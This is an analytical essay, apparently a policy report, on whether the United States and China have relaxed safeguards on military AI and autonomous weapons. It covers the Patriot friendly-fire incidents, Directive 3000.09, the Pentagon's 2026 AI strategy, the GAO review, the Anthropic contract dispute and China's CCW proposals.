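One reason to expect restraint, according to Horowitz, is that "militaries want their systems to work". A weapon with serious safety flaws works poorly and may kill the people who use it. He points out that modern armed forces test their systems strictly. In the American military, the fear that nobody can fully validate AI in critical systems is a major obstacle to adopting it. Commanders also want to keep control of their weapons so they can decide whether a conflict escalates.

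Horowitz writes mainly about nuclear forces, where a single error could be catastrophic, and says that trust matters much more for these forces than for ordinary weapons. His argument is therefore less persuasive when applied to a cheap attack drone.

Commanders may also want a reliable weapon but not know that theirs is unreliable. An army cannot fully rehearse a war against an enemy who is trying to deceive it. Scharre said in his 80,000 Hours interview that a system may do well in testing, but "we don't know what the enemy is going to do". Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a report by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which likewise warned that combat data are messy and that hostile forces can manipulate what a system collects.

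Even without deception, soldiers may use a weapon in ways its designers did not expect. *Machine Failing* gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War, when the Patriot, an American air and missile defence system, failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's computer tracked targets less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

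Other failures may appear only when an army uses a weapon on a large scale. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target once in every 1,000 flights. A programme of 200 test flights would have an 82 percent chance of not revealing the fault, while 5,000 missions would lead to five wrong attacks on average. Drones that run the same software also share its faults, so one unusual situation, or one trick by the enemy, could make many of them fail at once.

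Testing helps only if officials act on the results, and urgency can lead them to discount faults. Auditors found that earlier in the Patriot's development, the Army had thought it necessary to go ahead with production even though tests had identified major problems. Horowitz himself argues that nuclear-armed states are more likely to use AI dangerously if they doubt that their forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. He also thinks that governments expecting wars at machine speed may want to adopt AI faster than their officers do. In that case, governments could overrule commanders who still want reliable weapons.

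The argument from reliability is most convincing for failures that are common enough to show up in tests and that hurt the side using the weapon. It gives much less reason to expect militaries to guard against rare failures or those that mainly harm civilians.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot had three friendly-fire incidents in less than two weeks. *Machine Failing* recounts that on March 23 a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. About a week after that, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot. These were a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, as Fox News reported, and an official review still called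 the system a "substantial success".

The Army had ample warning. The Patriot's technology for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones had performed poorly in training exercises. Operational testing had also identified a risk that the system would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Nobody corrected this problem or covered it in operators' training. The Defense Science Board, which advises the defense secretary, reviewed the incidents and said the fault behind them was "not exactly a surprise", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

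Human supervision did not make up for the missing fix. The crews were relatively inexperienced and relied too heavily on the system's automated outputs. In the Tornado case, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. SpaceNews reports that the panel thought the Patriots had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The panel also found that the Patriots could not combine data from their own radar with data from other sensors on the battlefield. An operator who doubted the screen therefore had little time and little independent information to overrule the system. For this reason, *Machine Failing* argues that more experienced crews probably could not have reduced the risk much.

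At least one problem was harder to predict. When Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks", or false signs of a ballistic missile. A test of a single battery would miss this kind of fault. Ghost tracks may help explain the F/A-18C shootdown but not the other two incidents.

*Machine Failing* puts most of the blame on how the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, had developed the software since at least 1985. They built each upgrade before operators had much chance to try it, and by the time operators did, it was too late to change the basic design. The pressure that mattered in 2003 came from having only a minute to make a decision, and *Machine Failing* does not blame competition with another great power. The case shows that an army may go to war with a weapon that has known faults even when it has every reason to want a reliable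 one, but it does not show that having a rival makes this more likely.

The Patriots killed three airmen in the sky, which also complicates a common view about where autonomous weapons are safe. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues that they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians. People make similar mistakes. Ramos led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and approved an attack that wounded two Rangers, after intercepted radio messages and reports from his own men all suggested that the targets were the enemy. A fair test of an autonomous weapon would compare its errors with those of people in the same conditions.

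### Competition in speed

By the 1980s, countries had begun to automate their air and missile defences because incoming missiles could arrive too fast for people to respond. The worry now is that the same need for speed will push countries to automate other kinds of fighting. Robert Work raised this problem when he asked about rivals who hand decisions to faster machines.

1. Two armies each need 10 minutes to find a target, approve an attack and fire.
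2. One army automates the search and the firing, which cuts its time to four minutes. The other army's targets have often moved by the time it is ready, so it automates the same steps.
3. The first army then lets software approve some attacks and gets down to 30 seconds. Human approval is now the other army's main delay.
4. The other army gives up human approval too. Neither army is faster than its enemy any more, and both have less control than they had at the start.

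The armies in this example run all their tests, but they give up the safeguard of human approval, even if the software is reliable. If each army would rather keep human approval but fears being slower, this is a race to the bottom.

The fourth step is not inevitable, because a fast decision is useful only if it is good enough. Scharre thinks competition will push militaries towards more automation, but he says they can choose how to automate and that human judgment remains valuable. Armies also automate for reasons unrelated to speed. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz says some Ukrainian weapons can finish an attack by themselves if jamming cuts their data link in the last kilometre. An army might want that ability against any enemy with jammers, even one that makes decisions slowly, so a rise in autonomy is weak evidence that militaries are competing on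 speed.

Once both militaries have delegated decisions, their systems could escalate a clash before anyone intervenes. For example, uncrewed American and Chinese boats might be patrolling the same waters, each under instructions to defend itself. If one boat detects a radar lock and its software treats that as the start of an attack, it could fire. Boats on the other side could fire back, and more could join in before either headquarters knows what happened first, even though every boat has followed its instructions. Scharre points out that a person told to defend himself but not start a war will do his best to work out what that means. Scharre is not sure that AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions in the same way.

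The F-16 incident in 2003 began similarly, with a radar lock that led to an attack on the radar. But a human pilot fired the missile, and the pilot and the Patriot crew both served in the American military, which made the mistake easier to sort out than it would be between rivals.

According to Horowitz, a fast conventional war could raise the risk of nuclear war. Leaders who feared losing before they had time to think might prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or authorise subordinates in advance to use them. He adds that this might not happen, because states already plan for rapid defeats and software that recognises a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time.

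There is good evidence that fast missiles led many countries to automate their defences, and that these systems have sometimes fired at the wrong aircraft. The idea that two automated armies could draw each other into war is conjecture. Scharre says that militaries have not widely used the automatic modes of existing defences in combat, and he expects warfare at machine speed to take decades to arrive. His best examples of fast systems getting out of control come from financial markets. Horowitz thinks it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect stability between nuclear powers. Still, people in both countries have taken the possibility seriously. Some Chinese scholars write of a "battlefield singularity", in which combat becomes too fast for human decisions, and some Americans call a similar idea "hyperwar".

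## Has the United States relaxed its safeguards?

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to accept more risk from AI in exchange for speed. Since then the Pentagon has shortened some weapons reviews, proposed a large cut to its testing office and tried to remove an AI company's limits on how its software could be used. The Pentagon's written policy now allows more risk, but the main American rule on autonomous weapons has no publicly known replacement, and there is little evidence about whether weapons and targeting aids now get fewer checks in practice.

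### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Depending on the weapon and the situation, a commander may exercise enough judgment by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then finds its own targets.

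The Pentagon's testing rules require every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and testers must look for unexpected behaviour. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for instructions. If engineers change the software after the first operational tests, testers must check that the change has not damaged a critical safety feature. These rules apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, so a service cannot avoid them by calling the weapon a prototype.

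Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, in two rounds.

1. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. They check that it leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and comes with a plan for realistic tests. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.
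2. The military service develops and tests the weapon.
3. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research, and the three officials examine the results. They now need evidence that the human controls work, that operators have adequate training, that someone will monitor the weapon in use, and that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it misbehaves. Lawyers must have completed a further review.
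4. If the service later makes substantial changes to the algorithms, mission, targets or setting, the weapon needs both rounds again.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. Supervised defences that protect bases, vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle are also exempt, as long as they target objects rather than people. Missile defences like the Patriot would probably qualify, even though Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. But a commander who wanted to let a semi-autonomous drone such as the Altius choose its own targets would need specific approval first.

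In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the review in which three senior officials confirm that a weapon has gone through testing and legal review. A weapon with a waiver must still go through both.

When the Pentagon issued the 2023 version of the directive, Horowitz, whose office was then in charge of the policy, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Pentagon could therefore field many more autonomous weapons without relaxing this safeguard.

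The directive also leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion matters most in practice because a decision-support system that proposes targets is usually not part of a weapon. The directive's tests and reviews then do not apply to it, even if aircraft later bomb every target it proposes.

### The principles of 2020 and the tenets of 2021

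For software outside the directive, the Pentagon has relied mainly on memos. In February 2020 the defense secretary adopted five ethical principles for AI. Staff must use judgment and remain responsible for what AI does. They must try to minimise unintended bias, and they must understand how a system works and be able to audit its data sources. Each system must have defined uses and be tested for them throughout its life, and people must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

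The 2023 directive made these principles part of the rules for weapons, but they have less force for other software. In May 2021 the deputy secretary added six "tenets" of responsible AI, which mainly stress oversight, verification, real-time monitoring and work with allies. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's later review of the tenets, told NPR that the Pentagon has signaled that they should be implemented but that they are not a formal instruction, KJZZ reports. A 2022 plan divided the work of implementing them into 64 tasks.

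The Pentagon always presented responsible AI as a way to speed adoption as well as limit risk. In its 2022 plan, it argued that soldiers would adopt AI sooner if they trusted it, and the small division in charge of responsible AI also had to cut regulatory barriers. A later order to move faster is therefore a break with earlier policy only if it changed how much risk staff should accept.

### The January 2026 strategy

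Hegseth's order of January 9, 2026 did change this. In the AI strategy the Department of War (2026) issued that day, he told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and launched seven projects to show the pace he wanted. One of them, Agent Network, will develop AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Another project aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

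In the same strategy, Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth did not define the word or set a limit on how imperfect a system could be. He also offered no evidence for the comparison, and it probably does not hold for every use. His claim covers both programs that fill in travel forms, where poor alignment wastes time, and programs that rank targets, where it could get civilians killed.

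The directive also allows some risk, since it requires only that failures fall to "acceptable levels". But officials decide what level is acceptable for each weapon they review. Hegseth decided this in advance for everyone, so the passage is strong evidence of a greater willingness to take risks, at least on paper.

Hegseth's instruction on testing is harder to interpret. He told staff to "eliminate blockers to" a list of activities that includes data sharing, contracting, hiring and "test and evaluation and certification". Read literally, this could be an order to remove whatever delays testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is itself one of the obstacles. Hegseth added that officials should approach trade-offs about risk "as if we were at war". Most readers in the Pentagon would probably conclude that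 slow testing is now harder to justify.

The strategy also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", run by the under secretary for research and engineering, that can waive any requirement not in statute. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive the directive's testing rules as well as its senior review, without finding an urgent military need. Hegseth did not mention the directive, and it is not publicly known whether the board has waived any part of it.

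The choice of official is awkward too, because the same office checks autonomous weapons and is responsible for removing obstacles to them. Under the directive, the under secretary oversees early testing of these weapons and is one of the three people who approve them for development. Since August 2025, the under secretary has also supervised the Pentagon's AI office.

Hegseth wanted monthly reports on how quickly the projects deploy AI, and said future funding should depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. None of these measures directly counts errors or accidents, though serious failures might show up as poor results. He also wanted the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. That may be enough time to check a writing assistant, but it is very little for a model that helps plan attacks, especially if a replacement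 arrives a few months later.

Some of this is defensible. Hegseth wants soldiers to try AI early and report problems within days, and field trials can reveal faults that a laboratory misses. A longer trial with real crews might have revealed the Patriot fault behind the deaths at Dhahran. But trying AI early works better for a planning tool, whose mistakes a person may catch, than for a weapon whose first serious mistake kills someone.

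Hegseth redefined responsible AI without repealing the 2020 principles or the 2021 tenets. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", his new strategy banned models with ideological "tuning" and demanded models free from suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses. He also told the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, which is supposed to take precedence if it conflicts with the principles.

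The strategy was one of three coordinated memos the Pentagon issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's alert to defence contractors. In the strategy, Hegseth called military AI a race but did not name China.

### The June 2026 order to revise the directive

President Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on June 5, 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, so that the rules would keep pace with AI, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The memorandum's wider aim, as quoted by Just Security, is to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI" in intelligence and war.

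The 90 days ended on September 3. The January 2023 text is the latest version publicly known, and two October press reports on Pentagon AI policy, one by KJZZ and the other Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), mention no successor. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision without publicizing it.

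The order to update the directive does not require the Pentagon to weaken it. The think-tank paper recommends treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which could bring targeting software under the directive for the first time. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears that the revision will weaken the directive instead. He told the news site NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he did not want the Pentagon "to move so fast" that it changed policy without thinking about the consequences. Horowitz, who oversaw the previous revision, was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

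The order is evidence that the administration wants to revisit the main American safeguard. The new text is not yet public, so the order does not show that the safeguard has been removed.

### What GAO found inside 10 projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, requested by Congress and published on October 14, 2026, is the most detailed public review of how the Pentagon applies its own guidance. GAO surveyed 10 parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the 10 were the five main military services, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

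EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the fullest account of the answers.

| Question | Answers from the 10 offices |
|---|---|
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Will someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |
| Has the office set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body? | 9 yes |
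| Has it taken steps to set up oversight activities? | 7 yes |
| Do any of the project's requirements match the responsible-AI tenets? | 4 no |

The last answer sounds the worst, but its meaning is uncertain. EconoTimes reported that the four officials said no requirements matched the tenets, while KJZZ reported more loosely that the requirements were not "aligned" with them. Under either wording, a project may have strict safety requirements that nobody has compared with the 2021 memo. Czyz also pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage.

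According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps told GAO in a written answer that its staff could not get the Pentagon's responsible-AI tools on classified networks. The Air Force said in another that companies did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms behind their models. Both problems make the 2020 principles harder to follow. Staff cannot audit a model, for example, without enough information about its data and algorithms.

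GAO warned that 10 projects cannot represent the whole department. The Pentagon counted 378 AI projects in February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher, so the survey covered less than 3 percent of them. Even in a random sample, if three of 10 offices did not know whether anyone would monitor their system, the share across the Pentagon could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The survey does show that such gaps exist in at least a few projects, including at large organisations.

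The survey cannot show any effect of the January strategy, because the offices answered between June 12 and August 14, 2025, almost five months before Hegseth issued the strategy. There is also no earlier survey to compare it with.

The council where different parts of the Pentagon discuss responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024, before the Trump administration took office, and resumed only in August 2025. Officials told GAO that they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI, so some of that work also concerned safety. Military Times reports that officials from four components said they had run into problems while the council wasn't meeting that more collaboration could have helped with.

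In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan remained unfinished. Officials did not expect to fill the seven vacant posts in the Responsible AI Division while their office was reorganising. GAO did not report how many people had worked there before, so the vacancies do not necessarily mean that staff were cut. The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and to address the division's staffing needs. By October 22 it had done neither, according to KJZZ.

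The review is better evidence that the Pentagon never finished some of its safeguards than that it has since dismantled them. A military that adopts AI faster without finishing its safeguards is still taking more risk, because more systems will pass through the same incomplete process.

### A smaller testing office

The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). This would be a real reduction in safeguards. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, approves test plans for the largest programmes and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards. It also decides how much retesting a weapon needs after a software change.

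If Congress agreed to the cut, the directive would not change, but fewer people would be available to enforce it. Testing would not fall by two-thirds, because the military services run many of their own tests. The main loss would be independent scrutiny, which matters because a service that has spent years on a weapon has reasons to overlook its faults. An independent testing office is supposed to catch gaps like the skipped tests in the V-22 programme.

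A budget request is only a proposal, however, and Congress may refuse it.

### Faster approval of counter-drone weapons

The memo that Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026 applies the January approach to counter-drone weapons. It speeds up legal reviews and bans duplicate safety reviews. Anyone who rejects a request must also sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work, according to ExecutiveGov, but the Pentagon announced no equivalent duty for officials who approve one. If an official does not act within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify Hegseth's office.

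Officials must also grant temporary approvals when tests point to "low or manageable" risk, so that units can use a weapon while others finish the paperwork for full approval. A weapon with no test results would still not qualify.

The Pentagon's announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the memo does not authorise anyone to compromise the safety of the public or troops. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November.

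Faster approval is easier to defend for counter-drone weapons than for most others. A base with no protection against drones is already in danger, so officials should consider the harm delay could cause. Counter-drone weapons also target machines, and many would be exempt from the directive's senior review anyway because they are defensive and supervised by humans. The memo weakens some checks, but it is poor evidence of how the Pentagon would treat an autonomous weapon that targets people.

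### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, two days after signing the counter-drone memo, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer will lead. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reports that he also announced a study called Project Meridian under Elon Musk, former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Anduril founder Palmer Luckey. Luckey's company stands to profit if the Pentagon buys more drones. Former defence officials told The Intercept that the plans invited waste, fraud and abuse.

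Creating a new command does not remove a safeguard. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar command for robotic and autonomous systems, which would handle joint training and doctrine. The directive requires training and doctrine before fielding, and one organisation might do them better than several services working separately. The new command might also push hard for faster fielding. Its testing budget, and whether its weapons go through the senior review, will be evidence of its effect on safeguards.

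### The dispute with Anthropic

Some limits on military AI come from the companies that supply it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, barred the Pentagon from using it in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. Hegseth's January strategy gave officials until July 8 to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop the two limits from its contract, the company refused, according to Liang.

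The Pentagon responded in February and March with measures that Liang calls unprecedented against a leading American technology company. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and on October 13 it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case.

Hegseth wrote in the strategy that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". On this view, Congress and the government decide what the military may do, and a supplier should not add further rules. A commander who relied on a model in wartime would also have good reason to worry if a company could object to how he used it. The terms Anthropic refused to give up show that it thinks two uses should stay off limits even where the law permits them.

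The limit on autonomous weapons was stricter than the Pentagon's own policy, since Directive 3000.09 allows such weapons after review. Removing the limit would not change the government's rules. But it was already in place as an extra safeguard that did not depend on officials enforcing their own policy. The Pentagon therefore tried to remove a safeguard and was willing to punish a major supplier to do so.

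The Pentagon may have objected more to a supplier having a veto than to either limit. The dispute is stronger evidence of who the Pentagon thinks should set the rules than of what it intends to build. It does not show that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in a fully autonomous weapon.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

The 2026 war in Iran is the most important test of American practice, but there is little public evidence of how the military used AI in it. NOTUS writes that AI systems such as Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets in conflicts like this one. It also cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. "Orchestrate" could mean anything from summarising intelligence to ranking targets and scheduling aircraft, and these uses carry very different risks.

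NOTUS reports that the United States struck an Iranian girls' school by mistake in the early days of the war. American records had labelled the school as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. NOTUS does not report that an AI system chose or misidentified the school.

If the reported cause is right, the error was already in the data, and a human analyst who trusted the same record could have made the same mistake. An AI system might still have contributed without malfunctioning, by using the old label to place the school on a list and making the entry look reliable enough that nobody questioned it. It is also possible that AI had no role in this strike.

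Speed could also have mattered. A thousand attacks in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how much time anyone spent on the school, because many teams probably worked in parallel and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war. To find out whether speed mattered, investigators would need to know when someone last confirmed the label, who was responsible for checking it, and whether staff had more time for such checks in earlier wars.

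Directive 3000.09 would probably not have helped prevent the strike, because targeting software generally falls outside it. The 2020 principles are more relevant, since they call for data sources that staff can audit, but they do not set a schedule for rechecking a building. The strike may reveal a serious weakness in American safeguards, but the public evidence does not show that the United States relaxed them or that AI caused the deaths.

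### Official assurances and new safeguards

A defence official told NOTUS in June 2026 that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it allows officials to approve weapons that choose their own targets.

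The official may have been describing practice rather than the text. If so, the statement is some evidence that the Pentagon had not begun to hand over decisions to use force, though the Pentagon can choose which decisions count as "critical". A human in the loop could also be studying each target or approving a long list, so we cannot tell from the statement how much checking takes place.

The Pentagon's new rules on AI-written software are firmer evidence that the United States has not relaxed its safeguards everywhere. The rules took effect on September 8, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and put it through the same or similar checks as code that people write. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. Teams must also record which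 models they used so that others can trace faults later.

The rules are part of a policy called "Accelerated Mission Software". The Pentagon expects AI to speed up programming, but it added a human check where a mistake could be dangerous. This suggests that its leaders do not now see every safeguard as an obstacle. But the rules cover how people write software, not how a finished targeting system behaves or how carefully its users check the results.

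Some members of Congress want to go further. On September 21 three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote of their "growing concern" that agencies had put rapid adoption ahead of governance, according to Military Times. By then the Republican-controlled Senate Armed Services Committee had put much of a bill by Reed and Coons into its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027.

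According to Liang, the draft the committee finished on June 10 would write the directive's senior review into law and require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to record how systems select targets and keep a central store of data on failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

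Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in statute, so putting the review into law would stop the board from waiving it, unless Congress added a waiver of its own. The records of failures would also help outsiders tell whether risks were rising, which is now almost impossible. But the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NOTUS notes that it does not spell out what that judgment would look like.

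The Senate draft would have the office responsible for testing ensure that the weapons work as expected against a real enemy, but that office might lose most of its funding just as the law arrives. As of June, the draft had not reached the Senate floor. The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and let it decide most of the details.

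## Has China relaxed its safeguards?

The public evidence does not show whether the PLA has weakened its safeguards on military AI. China publishes much less than the United States about how it tests weapons, so outsiders must rely on diplomatic papers, military journals, procurement notices, a parade and the claims of foreign officials.

### What the sources can show

Official papers record what the Chinese government wants other governments to hear. A public promise has some value because critics can hold the government to it, but it does not show what orders the PLA has received. Kania (2018) writes in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the PLA has traditionally practised "legal warfare", using international law to restrict an adversary while trying to avoid restrictions on itself.

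Chinese military journals are probably more candid, since their authors write for colleagues at home. Bresnick (2024) read 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 for *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and concentrated on the 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Some of these writers may know nothing about secret programmes, and those who do cannot write about them. Open criticism of the PLA can also damage a career, so Bresnick treated recommendations for improvement as signs of a weakness. This is reasonable, but an engineer may ask for better sensors even when the existing ones are adequate.

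Another CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on a collection of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The collection includes no classified purchases or major weapons. It also cannot show whether a supplier delivered a working product or whether any unit now uses it.

A parade shows what an aircraft looks like but not what its software can do. Foreign intelligence officials may know more, but readers cannot check their claims, and American officials who want money for drones have a reason to emphasise Chinese ones.

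### Five traits of an "unacceptable" weapon

In December 2016 China told the CCW talks that it supported a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Its next paper, in April 2018, did not repeat this support and described such weapons so narrowly that few would qualify. A few days later its delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban, but only on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. On the same day, Kania notes, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements were compatible because a ban on using these weapons would still allow countries to build them.

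China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) kept the 2018 description and proposed prohibiting the weapons themselves, on the model of an existing protocol against blinding lasers. An "unacceptable" weapon has five traits:

1. Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: no person intervenes in the task or controls the weapon at any point while it carries the task out.
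3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China proposed a ban on weapons with all five traits, so a weapon with only four would not be covered. The diplomats wrote that the list was "not limited to" these five, but if a weapon must have every trait on the list, adding traits would narrow the ban rather than broaden it.

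Some common types of military AI would fare as follows on a plain reading of the paper.

| System | Why the ban would not cover it | Would it be "acceptable"? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that finds and destroys radars by itself, like the Harpy | It attacks one kind of target and does not learn | Only if a person can call it off |
| A drone that chooses which soldiers to attack, with a recall signal | A person can stop it | Probably, if it can tell soldiers from civilians |
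| A drone that finishes its attack after jamming cuts its link | It does not attack regardless of target | Probably not, since nobody can suspend it |
| Software that proposes targets for crewed aircraft | It is not a weapon | The paper does not cover it |

The second row is the most important. China's proposal would allow machines that decide which people to kill, which many campaigners want to ban, if the machines had an off switch. The proposal would rule out very little of military value, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks and few commanders would want a weapon that nobody could stop.

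By contrast, seven European countries proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Their ban would apply whether or not a weapon learned or killed indiscriminately.

*China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, quotes researchers who call the definition restrictive but report that the Chinese delegates they interviewed disagreed. The delegates thought that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. If so, the ban would stop weapons that somebody might otherwise build. But it would cover a weapon without oversight only if the weapon also had the other traits in the definition, and its makers could avoid the ban by adding a way to switch it off.

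The PLA has used a much broader definition than the diplomats. Kania quotes its 2011 dictionary of military terms, which describes an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. That would include most of the weapons the diplomats leave out. The dictionary is old, but it suggests that PLA officers counted more than the extreme machines in the UN papers as autonomous weapons.

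Weapons that China considers acceptable must always be under human control, comply with the law of war and allow people to suspend them at any time. That last condition is arguably stricter than Directive 3000.09, which lets a weapon keep attacking without further orders within the limits its commander set. But the directive assigns reviews to particular officials, whereas China proposed that each country choose its own measures. The paper also does not explain how to treat weapons that fall between the two classes, such as the drone that continues after jamming.

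### Promises from 2021 to 2025

China's broadest statement of principle is its Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). In it, China called on countries to keep weapons under human control, try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time, train operators and hold humans responsible for what AI does. It also urged them to avoid the "premature use" of technologies that could have serious consequences. This comes close to a rule against rushing, but China did not define "premature" or say who would decide whether a use was premature.

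In April 2025 China made a more practical proposal. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for a testing and assessment system based on how risky an AI system is. In a white paper on arms control that November, the government wrote that China "highlights the necessity to establish a quality control system" for military AI, in the ministry's English version. The wording may be a quirk of translation, but it suggests that China was still building some of its safeguards in late 2025, since a government that already had such a system in full operation would more naturally have described it.

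The government also wrote in the white paper that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, reads the document as a sign that Beijing wants to shape new security norms, which gives it a reason to present its own conduct favourably. China's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW, also from November, repeats the general principles and adds no new definition of an autonomous weapon.

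These papers contain one possible sign that China has weakened its safeguards. In 2021 and 2022 China wrote that people should be able to suspend a weapon at any time. In the three documents from 2025, China keeps its general commitment to human control or to a "people-centered" approach, but the passages on military AI omit both suspension and the warning about premature use. This evidence is too thin to show a retreat, because the passages are short and China cites its 2021 paper with approval in all three documents.

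### What "intelligentized" warfare implies

Chinese military writers describe modernization as three overlapping stages, which Stokes (2024) summarized in testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress. Mechanization means fielding modern equipment, and informatization means connecting it to networks. Intelligentization means building AI and other new technologies into the whole force. In 2017, Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up the third stage, and he wants the PLA to "basically complete" its modernization by 2035.

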